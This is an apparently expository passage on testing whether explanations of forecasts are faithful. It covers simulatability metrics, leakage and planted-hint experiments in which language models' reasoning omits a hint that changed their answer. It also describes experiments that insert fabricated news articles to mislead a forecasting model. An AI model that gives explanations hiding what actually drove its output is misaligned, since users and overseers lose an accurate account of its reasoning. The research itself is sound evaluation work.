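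The researchers also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from them.

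The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the coefficient responsible for it and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. For each patient characteristic, and for some pairs of characteristics, the model has a graph that converts the patient's values into a risk score. It adds these scores to a baseline to get a total s, then converts the total into a probability:

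p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Age contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and up to +0.35 for those over 85. With no other contributions, the predicted risk would be about 8% for a patient under 50 and up to about 14% for one over 85. An explanation can take these contributions directly from the model, much as anyone can read the 10 in the toy forecaster's rule.

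The new model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The new model had again learned that asthma lowers risk, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do, perhaps because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. Doctors can set the graph of such an effect to zero or redraw it without retraining the model.

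An explanation of one prediction might read, "This patient's asthma lowered her predicted risk." It is faithful, and it is useful because it would alarm a doctor. If an explainer had instead attributed the low predicted risk to a normal temperature and steady breathing, a doctor would have found that sensible and might have sent the patient home.

Accuracy scores wouldn't have revealed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule probably improved the scores. The rule would have become dangerous only when doctors used the forecasts to decide on treatment. Caruana (2022) said in slides for a talk that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. A faithful explanation can help with both uses because it describes the model's rule, which is the same in either case.

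The pneumonia case is only a partial answer to the grid operator. The explanation was trustworthy because people could read the model. With a black box, they would first have to establish that the explanation was faithful.

People affected by a forecast have a different use for its explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was in fact good. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved," and an Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what that meant in practice.

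The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

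The court didn't use the term faithfulness or prescribe a technical test for it, but the words "actually applied" require something close to it. A list of common reasons for failing credit checks wouldn't meet the requirement, however sensible the list was. The requirement also doesn't depend on whether the assessment was a good forecast. A credit assessment is in effect a forecast of whether a customer will pay. The operator refused her the contract, so she never had the chance to pay or default on it, and the forecast's accuracy can't be measured. The explanation can still be right or wrong, and a correct one would help her challenge the decision, for instance by finding an error in her data.

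### The reason for a forecast and a good reason for it

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates a motivating reason, for which someone acts, from a normative reason, which counts in favor of the action. Jonathan Dancy, one of the philosophers it discusses, holds that both are the same kind of thing, and that we use one idea of a reason to answer two questions: what led the person to act, and whether it was a good reason.

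One of the encyclopedia's examples is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she told the public that she was acting to reduce obesity, she would be giving a good reason for the tax but not her own reason. The cold-weather explanation of the accurate December forecast has the same fault. Othello, by contrast, kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. He had no good reason to kill her, but an account of his motive can still be correct, just as the explanation of the 110 can.

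Othello's mistake also has a counterpart in forecasting. Suppose the calendar that feeds the toy forecaster wrongly lists a holiday, so the holiday flag is on and the forecaster adds 10. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be someone's reason for acting. Alvarez argues that it can only appear to be one, because all reasons for action are facts. The explanation "because the holiday flag was on" avoids this dispute because, unlike "because there was a holiday," it is true whether or not the calendar is right.

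The analogy fails in an important way. On an influential view, a person who acts for a reason must see it as counting in favor of the action, which the toy forecaster can't do. Some philosophers reject this view, partly because animals and young children may act for reasons without being able to think of them as good reasons. But most accounts require the agent at least to believe or know what it acts on, and the toy forecaster has no beliefs because it is just a rule that adds 10.

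The encyclopedia's third category, explanatory reasons, fits better. An explanatory reason accounts for an action whether or not it favored the action or motivated the person. The fact that the flag was on explains the forecast in this sense, without any assumption about what the forecaster thinks. Language models make the comparison harder to judge because they write about evidence as though weighing it, but explanatory reasons work for them too. Explanatory reasons also include causes that no sensible forecaster would offer as a reason to expect an outcome. If removing a comma from the prompt would have changed a model's forecast that a candidate will win from 60% to 45%, then the comma is part of what produced the 60%, and a complete and faithful explanation would have to mention it.

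## Testing an explanation by predicting the forecaster

Someone who understands how a forecaster works should be able to predict its forecasts, including the bad ones. Researchers test an explanation by giving it to an observer, either a person or a language model, who then tries to predict the forecaster's output. The better the predictions, the higher the explanation's simulatability. The predictions are scored against the forecaster's actual output, so the test doesn't require knowing how the forecasted event turned out.

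In the holiday week, the toy forecaster started from 100, added 10 for the holiday and predicted 110. An observer sees these numbers and knows that both the holiday and a cold spell are coming. The evaluator then asks what the forecaster would have predicted without the holiday, with everything else unchanged. For that input, the forecaster predicts 100.

| Text the observer reads | Observer's prediction | Error |
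|---|---|---|
| "It added 10 for the holiday" | 100 | 0 |
| "It added 10 for the cold spell" | 110 | 10 |
| None | 105 | 5 |

Without a text, the observer can't tell which event produced the increase, so it predicts a value halfway between the two possibilities and is off by 5. The faithful text reduces the error to 0, and the unfaithful one raises it to 10. The row with no text matters because an observer may predict well without an explanation.

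The result also depends on what the evaluator changes. If the evaluator had lowered last week's demand to 95 and left the rest alone, the forecaster would have output 105, and an observer with either explanation would have predicted that. The cold-spell explanation leads the observer to a wrong prediction only in weeks that have one of the two events and not the other.

### XForecast's two tests

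Aksu and colleagues adapted this idea to forecasters that output a series of numbers. Their first test, direct simulatability, has four steps:

1. The forecaster receives the history of a series and makes a forecast.
2. The explainer writes a text about the forecast.
3. An observer receives the history and the text, and predicts the forecast.
4. The researchers measure the distance between the prediction and the forecast.

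The observer was GPT-4, because tests with people are slow and expensive. The distance was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, which divides each error by the average size of the two numbers so that large and small series are comparable. The published scores fit the version with a maximum of 2. Over k time steps, its formula is:

sMAPE = (1/k) × Σ |f − g| / ((|f| + |g|) / 2)

where f is the forecaster's value and g is the observer's prediction of it. If the toy forecaster outputs 100 and the observer predicts 110, the sMAPE is 10/105, or about 0.095. Researchers normally use sMAPE to compare a forecast with the outcome, but here the outcome doesn't enter the formula. Aksu and colleagues note that their concern is whether the explanation is faithful to the forecaster, not whether the forecast is accurate.

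The second test, synthetic simulatability, uses a new series, because an explanation could do well on the direct test by describing one forecast closely without helping anyone predict the next. GPT-4 writes a short program that generates a series to match the explanation. The forecaster then forecasts the new series, and the observer tries to predict that forecast using the original explanation. For example, an explanation describing a volatile series that levels off might lead to another volatile series on a different scale. The test checks whether the explanation generalizes, but only to series that resemble its own description.

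The researchers ran both tests on yearly series from three public collections, Tourism, M3 and M1. The five forecasters were ARIMA and ETS, two classical statistical methods; DeepAR, an older type of neural network; and the Transformers PatchTST and Moirai. According to the paper's appendix, the explainer's final prompt also included an analysis of which time steps mattered most to the forecast, which the main description of the method doesn't mention. The explainer therefore had some evidence about the forecaster.

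### A text about the wrong forecast also helps

To check that the tests could tell good explanations from bad ones, Aksu and colleagues compared the right text with three controls. In one, the observer received no text. In another, the explainer wrote about a random forecast for the same series. In the last, the observer received an instruction to predict a constant value. These are the errors in predicting DeepAR's forecasts on the Tourism series:

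| Text the observer received | Direct test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.487 | 0.455 |
| About a random forecast | 0.287 | 0.341 |
| About DeepAR's forecast | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| Instruction to predict a constant | 2.00 | 1.44 |

The column labels follow the paper's appendix. The paper's main table of these controls swaps them, probably by mistake. The paper also gives a normalized score for the synthetic test, which is the error with the text divided by the sum of the errors with and without it. For ETS on Tourism, the published score is 0.41, which is close to the 0.42 calculated from the errors that the appendix labels as synthetic and far from the 0.17 calculated from the others.

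The constant instruction made predictions much worse, so the observer was at least following the text. The random forecast is a more demanding control. On the synthetic test, the right text lowered the error by 0.164 and the text about a random forecast lowered it by 0.114:

0.114 / 0.164 ≈ 70%

About 70% of the improvement therefore remained when the text explained a random forecast instead of the right one. The share on the direct test is 71%, so the doubt about the labels doesn't affect this result. For Moirai on the direct test, the share is almost 100%, because the error fell from 0.653 to 0.388 with a text about a random forecast and to 0.387 with the right text. The right text gave a lower error than the random one in all 30 combinations of forecaster, collection and test, so it contained some information specific to the forecast. But even a text about a random forecast gave a lower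 error than having no text in 28 of the 30.

The likely reason is that both texts draw on a real analysis of the series, which the explainer was told to make useful for forecasting. GPT-4 then rewrote each explanation as a short "tip" for someone forecasting the same series. The observer was told to continue the series using the tip, but not that the aim was to predict another model. Advice such as "this series changes slowly" would bring the observer closer to almost any sensible forecaster. It would also bring a wild guess closer to the toy forecaster's 110, without explaining the extra 10.

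The size of the improvement also depends on how poorly the observer predicts without an explanation. In a trial on the M1 series, GPT-4's error in predicting DeepAR fell from 0.467 without an explanation to 0.137 with one. For Llama-3, another language model, the error fell only from 0.190 to 0.183. The researchers chose GPT-4 because their tests need an observer that benefits from explanations. However, most of GPT-4's improvement only brought its error down to the level Llama-3 reached without an explanation.

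Aksu and colleagues also compared types of forecaster, using direct-test results whose labels agree with the appendix. On Tourism, the observer's error with a text from GPT-4 was 0.067 for ARIMA and 0.090 for ETS, against 0.293 for PatchTST and 0.392 for Moirai. They suggest that statistical models behave more simply and so are easier to explain in words. Statistical models are also easier to predict without an explanation. In the control experiment, the observer's error with no text was 0.407 for ARIMA and 0.653 for Moirai. The right text removed 83% of the error for ARIMA and 41% for Moirai, so the difference in error between them grew. This is reasonable evidence that texts help more with simple forecasters, but it doesn't show that the texts describe those forecasters more faithfully.

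Finally, the researchers compared the tests with people's performance, using 20 examples on which both tests gave the same verdict. Participants drew a forecast by hand, read the explanation and drew it again. Explanations that the tests had rated as useful improved the drawings by 5%, and the others made them 11% worse. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

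If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.42 means agreement in 71% of cases. In another part of the study, participants saw the forecast and judged whether the explanation was useful. Kappa for those judgments was 0.58, or 79% agreement. The drawings are better evidence, because people may call a text useful just because it is plausible. Both figures might have been lower if the study had included examples on which the two tests disagreed.

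### Texts that give away the forecast

The explanation "Demand will be 110 because of the cold spell" would score perfectly on the direct test even if the reason is false, because the observer only has to copy the number. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

Aksu and colleagues told their explainer not to use specific numbers, but a description of a forecast's shape can reveal nearly as much. In one of their examples, a series had fallen sharply and ARIMA forecast a flat line. The observer predicted that the fall would continue, with an error of 1.04. An explanation describing a "rather flat trajectory" reduced the error to 0.04. The researchers attribute the flat line to ARIMA's assumption that the data are stationary (roughly, that their statistical behavior doesn't change over time). The observer didn't need to know this assumption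 to predict the forecast, and the published excerpt of the explanation doesn't mention it.

Leakage is hard to avoid because good explanations usually mention their conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They therefore didn't penalize leakage and instead tried to stop it from dominating the score. Their method first checks whether an observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. The method then calculates how much the explanations improve the observer's accuracy within each group and gives the groups equal weight:

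LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%. The other 20 don't leak, and they lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 percentage points. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) weights the two groups equally, so it is only (40 − 10)/2 = 15 points.

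The correction can change which explanations score higher. Hase and colleagues tested language models that answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The observer predicted one model's answers 92% of the time when given that model's explanations, and people's answers 90% of the time when given theirs. After the correction, the human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 points and the model's had −1.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Crowdworkers' ratings were no substitute, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

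LAS reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't eliminate it. In the example above, the observer could have gained all 40 points in the leaking group by copying the answers, and those points still make up half the score. A more direct solution is to ask about an input the explanation wasn't written for, as in the question about the toy forecaster without its holiday.

### Predicting answers to new questions

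Testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions is known as counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no," the answer is right, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

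Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Observers then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They could use common sense to fill gaps but had to follow the explanation wherever it applied. The researchers discarded questions for which it implied nothing and calculated two scores from the rest:

Precision = correctly predicted answers / questions for which the explanation implied an answer

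Generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

For the toy forecaster, "it adds 10 for any holiday" is more general than "it adds 10 at Christmas" because it applies to more varied weeks. The two explanations are equally precise if the forecaster always does what they describe.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. For instance, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

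Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.01 to 0.02), so people's approval of an explanation did not indicate whether it would help them predict the model. Precision also did not follow the model's accuracy. On the factual questions, the models were right 76% of the time and precision was 80%. On a task of choosing which of two replies people preferred, accuracy was only 67%, but precision was 89%. These averages show that an observer can predict a model well on a task where it is often wrong, though the two tasks are too different to reveal much about what determines precision.

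The 80% figure has no baseline, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well observers would have done without the explanations. Some of their questions also tested general knowledge. In an example cited by Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The observer must then predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even an observer who fully understands that the model compares weights still needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

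### How much explanations help with current models

Mayne and colleagues addressed both problems. They took the new inputs from existing records, such as patients or employees who differed from the original person in at most two characteristics. They also measured the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes:

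NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy was 72.50% without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. The tasks included forecasts, such as whether an employee would soon leave or a cancer would return, as well as diagnoses, income estimates and moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with an NSG ranging from 11% for the smallest model to 37% for the best.

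Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading," meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Averaged over all models, the NSG was only 6% for moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. For one mid-sized model, Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made observers' predictions worse, with an NSG of −30%.

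Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. Even an observer who always knew a model's most likely answer would sometimes be wrong. For Qwen 3 32B, such an observer would reach an NSG of 78%, while the real observers reached 36%.

Some of the gain, however, came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not occur. When a model gave the same answer to both inputs, observers without an explanation still predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An observer could improve this way just by predicting fewer changes, without learning the model's criteria. Stronger observers made this mistake less often and gained about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

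The comparison with explanations from other models is the best check on this. It serves the same purpose as the random forecast in XForecast but is stricter, because the substitute explanation supports the same answer. The models' own explanations did slightly better in all five families, but the substitutes kept 88% to 95% of the gain. A substitute can also name the right criteria, so the remaining 5% to 12% isn't an estimate of how much of an explanation is faithful.

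Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found that much of the benefit carries over between models. They asked three small language models questions about a passage and had an observer predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. These are the gains for one of them, Llama-3-8B:

| Text the observer received | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
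|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage, in a fixed template | 16.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |

When the observer used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models, the average gain was still 18.2 points. The reasoning evidently contained a lot of information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. Changing the question may not have fully prevented leakage either. In one published example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the observation that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The correct prediction was that the model would decline to answer.

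In this experiment, evidence rewritten as fluent prose was far less helpful than a clumsy template that quoted the key sentence. This matters for numerical forecasters because their explainers often turn feature attributions into fluent prose.

### Tests in which explanations didn't help

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed a test, *ALMANACS*, that excludes several of these shortcuts. They point out that if a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a calculus lesson will help an observer predict its answers even though the lesson contains no information about the model. They therefore used questions without an objectively correct answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. The observer, GPT-4, saw ten earlier questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answer to a new question without an explanation. Some details in the new questions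 did not appear in the examples.

The test scores probabilities instead of plain answers, which would suit models that forecast events. A forecaster can move from 60% to 85% without changing its answer from "yes." If the model's probability of "yes" is y and the observer predicts q, the score for one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = y × ln(y/q) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − q))

Zero is perfect. If the model's probability is 60%, predicting 70% scores about 0.02 and predicting 85% scores about 0.18.

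Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation for two small language models, including the models' own stated reasons. The average scores (lower is better) were 0.10 and 0.08 without explanations and ranged from 0.08 to 0.10 with them, so no method reliably helped. GPT-4, the observer, could use a good explanation, however. On an artificial model built with a known rule, its score improved from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague but true description and 0.16 with the exact weights. The problem was therefore probably the explanations. Both language models date from 2023 and were weak even then, so newer ones may produce better explanations.

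In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide more recent negative evidence. They looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real users, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min," but it could return numbers above "max." When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The explanation that the parameter names misled the model is therefore well supported, even though the model's answer was plainly wrong.

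Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which edits would change such behavior. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labeled features gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant detail and the behavior but rarely connected them. When the detail did cause the behavior, one tool's outputs said so only 0.6% of the time. A forecast explanation that lists a holiday, a cold spell and rising demand has the same weakness, because the reader still has to guess which of them changed the forecast.

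This result doesn't contradict the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because the tools described internal activity and didn't give the model's own reasons. The prediction task was also harder. An investigator had considered even the edits that had no effect promising enough to try, so an observer couldn't dismiss them as irrelevant.

### Whether predictive help proves faithfulness

An explanation that helps an observer predict the forecaster may still be unfaithful. For example, the claim that the toy forecaster adds 10 for bank closures gives wrong predictions only in weeks with a bank strike or a holiday on which banks stay open, and an evaluator who samples only past weeks may never test such a week. Mayne and colleagues chose realistic records so that the changes would make sense, but realistic records also preserve the usual links between characteristics. The best inputs for exposing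 a false explanation are often unusual ones, where competing explanations imply different forecasts.

Even perfect predictions of the forecaster's output on every possible input would be strong evidence only for an explanation's claims about how the forecast depends on the inputs. They couldn't settle claims about the forecaster's internal steps, because different steps can produce the same forecasts. Predicting the forecaster is therefore enough to test an explanation by the behavioral standard that Mayne and colleagues use, but not by stricter standards.

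An explanation that doesn't help an observer predict the forecaster may still be faithful. Mills and colleagues regard simulatability as a necessary condition for an explanation that is both faithful and complete. An incomplete explanation can be true but of little use to an observer. The observer may also be unable to use a faithful explanation. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful by definition, yet no person could use them to predict its answers. An observer who already predicts the forecaster almost perfectly also has little to gain from any explanation.

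For a black-box forecaster, the most convincing result would be that explanations help observers predict its forecasts on new inputs clearly more than a suitable substitute text does, such as one written for another model that made the same forecast. Even that result would describe a set of explanations, not any particular one. GPT-5.2's explanations removed about a third of the observers' mistakes, but 7.7% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. A grid operator with one explanation of tomorrow's forecast can't tell from the average whether that explanation is misleading. If the operator can rerun the forecaster, a more direct check would be to change the input that the explanation names and see what happens to the forecast.

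## Testing an explanation by changing the evidence

Suppose a language model gives a 70% chance that a town's mayor will resign by June. Its prompt includes three news articles, about a police investigation, an opinion poll and a budget dispute. Its explanation for the forecast is that the poll shows voters turning against the mayor. An evaluator reruns the model three times, leaving out a different article each time. The forecast drops to 45% without the article on the investigation but stays at 70% without the one on the poll.

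The explanation has two faults. It omits the investigation, which affected the forecast, and it credits the poll, which apparently didn't. Any piece of evidence falls into one of four groups:

| | Explanation credits it | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast moves without it | Correct credit | Omission |
| Forecast stays the same without it | Apparent false credit | Correct silence |

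The evaluator can do all this before June, because the test compares forecasts with each other and not with the outcome.

Evaluators can more easily show that an explanation omits evidence the model used than that it cites evidence the model ignored. If deleting the investigation article reliably lowers the forecast, the article mattered. But deleting the poll article might change nothing even if the model relied on the poll, because the budget article might mention it too. The evaluator would have to delete both mentions to find out.

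Another way to look for false credit is to supply whatever the explanation describes as missing. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applies this test when a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that the option lacks something. The experimenter adds text that fills the gap and asks again. If the model still rejects the option, the stated reason probably had little influence. The experiment also includes a control text of the same length, because extra text can change an answer by itself.

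### Planted hints and inserted words

Earlier versions of the test mostly added evidence. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) planted hints in questions. A typical hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

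Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained a helper model to insert words that would change another model's prediction, and checked whether that model's explanation mentioned them. In the worst case, on a set of commonsense questions, the helper found insertions that changed the prediction but went unmentioned for 46% of the examples. Adding random insertions to the search raised the highest figure to 59%. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeded, so they don't estimate how often ordinary explanations leave something out.

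A hint test can score only the cases in which the hint changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues object that such cases disappear as models improve, which they call the vanishing signal problem. Experiments with the benchmark *LIBERTy* similarly found that proprietary language models reacted much less to demographic details, probably because of how their developers had trained them. Even so, *Lie to Me* (2026) recorded more than 10,000 cases in which a hint influenced a reasoning model. Deleting a real news article largely avoids the problem, because even an ideal forecaster should respond to relevant evidence.

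Deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint is surprisingly hard. In *Lie to Me*, a program that matched text patterns found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases with sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. A language model that judged the same kind of case found one in only 53.9%. Of the five hint types, sycophancy hints had the highest acknowledgment rate with the program and the second-lowest with the language model. One likely reason for such gaps is that a trace can mention a hint without giving it as a reason for the answer.

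Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that failing to mention a hint makes an explanation incomplete, not necessarily false. They tested three small language models, and the standard hint test labeled at least 80% of the relevant traces unfaithful. They then sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached about 90% with 16 traces. That is a lenient standard, however. If each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

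1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

and a user normally reads only one.

Their better evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the reasoning text, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

Direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

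Indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The new reasoning is the text that the model writes when it sees the hint. Suppose p is 10% with the old reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises p to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 points. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises p from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. In this case, most of the hint's influence passes through the text, even if the text never names the professor.

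With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The traces therefore affected the answers and weren't just stories added after the model had settled on one. Still, a reader who wants to know why the model chose B would want to hear about the professor. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to study the process in more detail by restarting the model from different points in a trace and seeing where the hint begins to shift the final answers.

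### Removing one news article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues applied the test to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the language model trained to forecast from retrieved news. Many of its questions are open-ended, such as where a court hearing will take place. The model gives an answer and the probability that it is right. It depends heavily on the articles. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when they contained the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

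The researchers deleted one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and reduced prompts. They sampled three completions for each prompt and averaged the stated probabilities. They counted a removal as high-impact if this average moved by more than 5 percentage points.

To measure changes in the reasoning, they calculated how similar the texts were, using the average of a word-overlap score and a character-sequence score. A language model writes something different on every run, so they corrected for ordinary variation:

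Change in reasoning = similarity among original traces − similarity between original and new traces

A result above zero means that deleting the article changed the text more than simply running the model again.

By this measure, the reasoning did not change after 107 (23%) of the 460 high-impact removals. Across all 1,303 pairs, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.215. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that articles often influence a forecast without any sign of that influence in the trace.

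### Is word overlap a fair measure?

The word-overlap score is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "The mayor will probably resign" and "The mayor will probably not resign" share five of six words, so they score 0.83 despite having opposite meanings. "She is likely to step down" has the same meaning as the first sentence but scores 0 against it. A trace whose assessment of the evidence has reversed could therefore still count as unchanged.

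The measure can also overstate faithfulness. If a trace summarizes every article, deleting one removes its summary, and the text changes even if the trace never connected that article with the forecast. So the 77% of high-impact removals that changed the reasoning aren't all examples of faithfulness.

Comparing the two texts is also an indirect way to find an omission. If the model wrote in the original trace that the investigation makes a resignation likely, and deleting the article lowers the forecast, the original trace was right about the investigation, whatever the model writes on a later run. Sarfati and colleagues recorded whether the model cited the removed article in its traces, but they didn't use this to calculate the 23% figure. A more direct measure would be the share of high-impact articles that the model never gave as a reason in the original trace.

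The measure of the forecast can also miss a change of answer, because the stated probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. If deleting an article makes the model switch from one court to another, with 60% confidence in each, the measured change is zero.

### Could chance produce the shifts?

The stated probability varies between runs of the same prompt, so two averages of three runs will differ even if the deleted article had no influence. If the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard deviation of the difference is

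s × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s

Assuming that the variation follows a normal distribution, chance alone would produce this many shifts larger than 0.05:

| Standard deviation between runs | Removals that would count as high-impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.066 | 35% |
| 0.10 | 54% |

In the study, 460 of 1,303 removals (35%) were high-impact. Run-to-run variation of less than 7 percentage points would therefore be enough to produce all of them.

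Sarfati and colleagues don't publish this variation. They expected the shifts to be distinguishable from it but don't report whether they were. The variation could be large, because even at the least random setting they tried, only 66% of the model's runs on a question gave the most common answer, and the removal experiment used a more random setting. They also compare every removal for a question with the same three original runs, so one unusual run among those three can make several articles look influential.

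Some of the 107 cases may therefore involve no hidden influence. Noise also weakens correlations, so the true correlation between forecast and reasoning may be higher than 0.215. With 30 completions per prompt instead of three, and a standard deviation of 0.066, chance alone would push fewer than 1% of removals over the threshold.

### Adding a fabricated article

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted one fabricated, misleading article into each of 489 prompts. Claude Sonnet, another language model, wrote the articles and judged whether each trace cited the inserted article and whether the trace accepted, weighed or rejected it.

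| What the forecaster did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the article and openly cited it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned the article but resisted it | 14.7% |
| Adopted the article without mentioning it | 2.5% |

On the remaining 1.6% of questions, the model neither followed the article nor mentioned it. Across all the questions, most forecasts relied on false evidence, and the explanations correctly named that evidence as the basis.

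When the model adopted the fabrication, it failed to mention the article on 2.9% of questions, far below the 23% from the removal experiment. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the two rates have different denominators. The methods also differ, with one relying on a judge and the other on text similarity. The 2.9% figure treats a question as openly cited if any of its three traces mentioned the article, but counting each completion separately raises it only to 3.8%.

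The kind of evidence probably explains much of the difference. An article written to mislead the forecaster on a specific question is hard to leave out of an explanation, whereas a real article may be one of five overlapping ones and move the forecast by only a few points. The low rate of silent adoption is therefore encouraging for dominant evidence, but we can infer little from it about minor influences.

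Using one model for both jobs creates another uncertainty, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can exploit patterns in synthetic inputs and favor their own text. Judges also need a clear rule for when an explanation credits a piece of evidence. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which reports that a fake news article changes the forecasts of language-model systems, requires more than a mention of the event in the article. Its judge decides whether the explanation's conclusion is based on that event, for example because it cites the event or its consequences as a reason.

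### Reading the change inside the network

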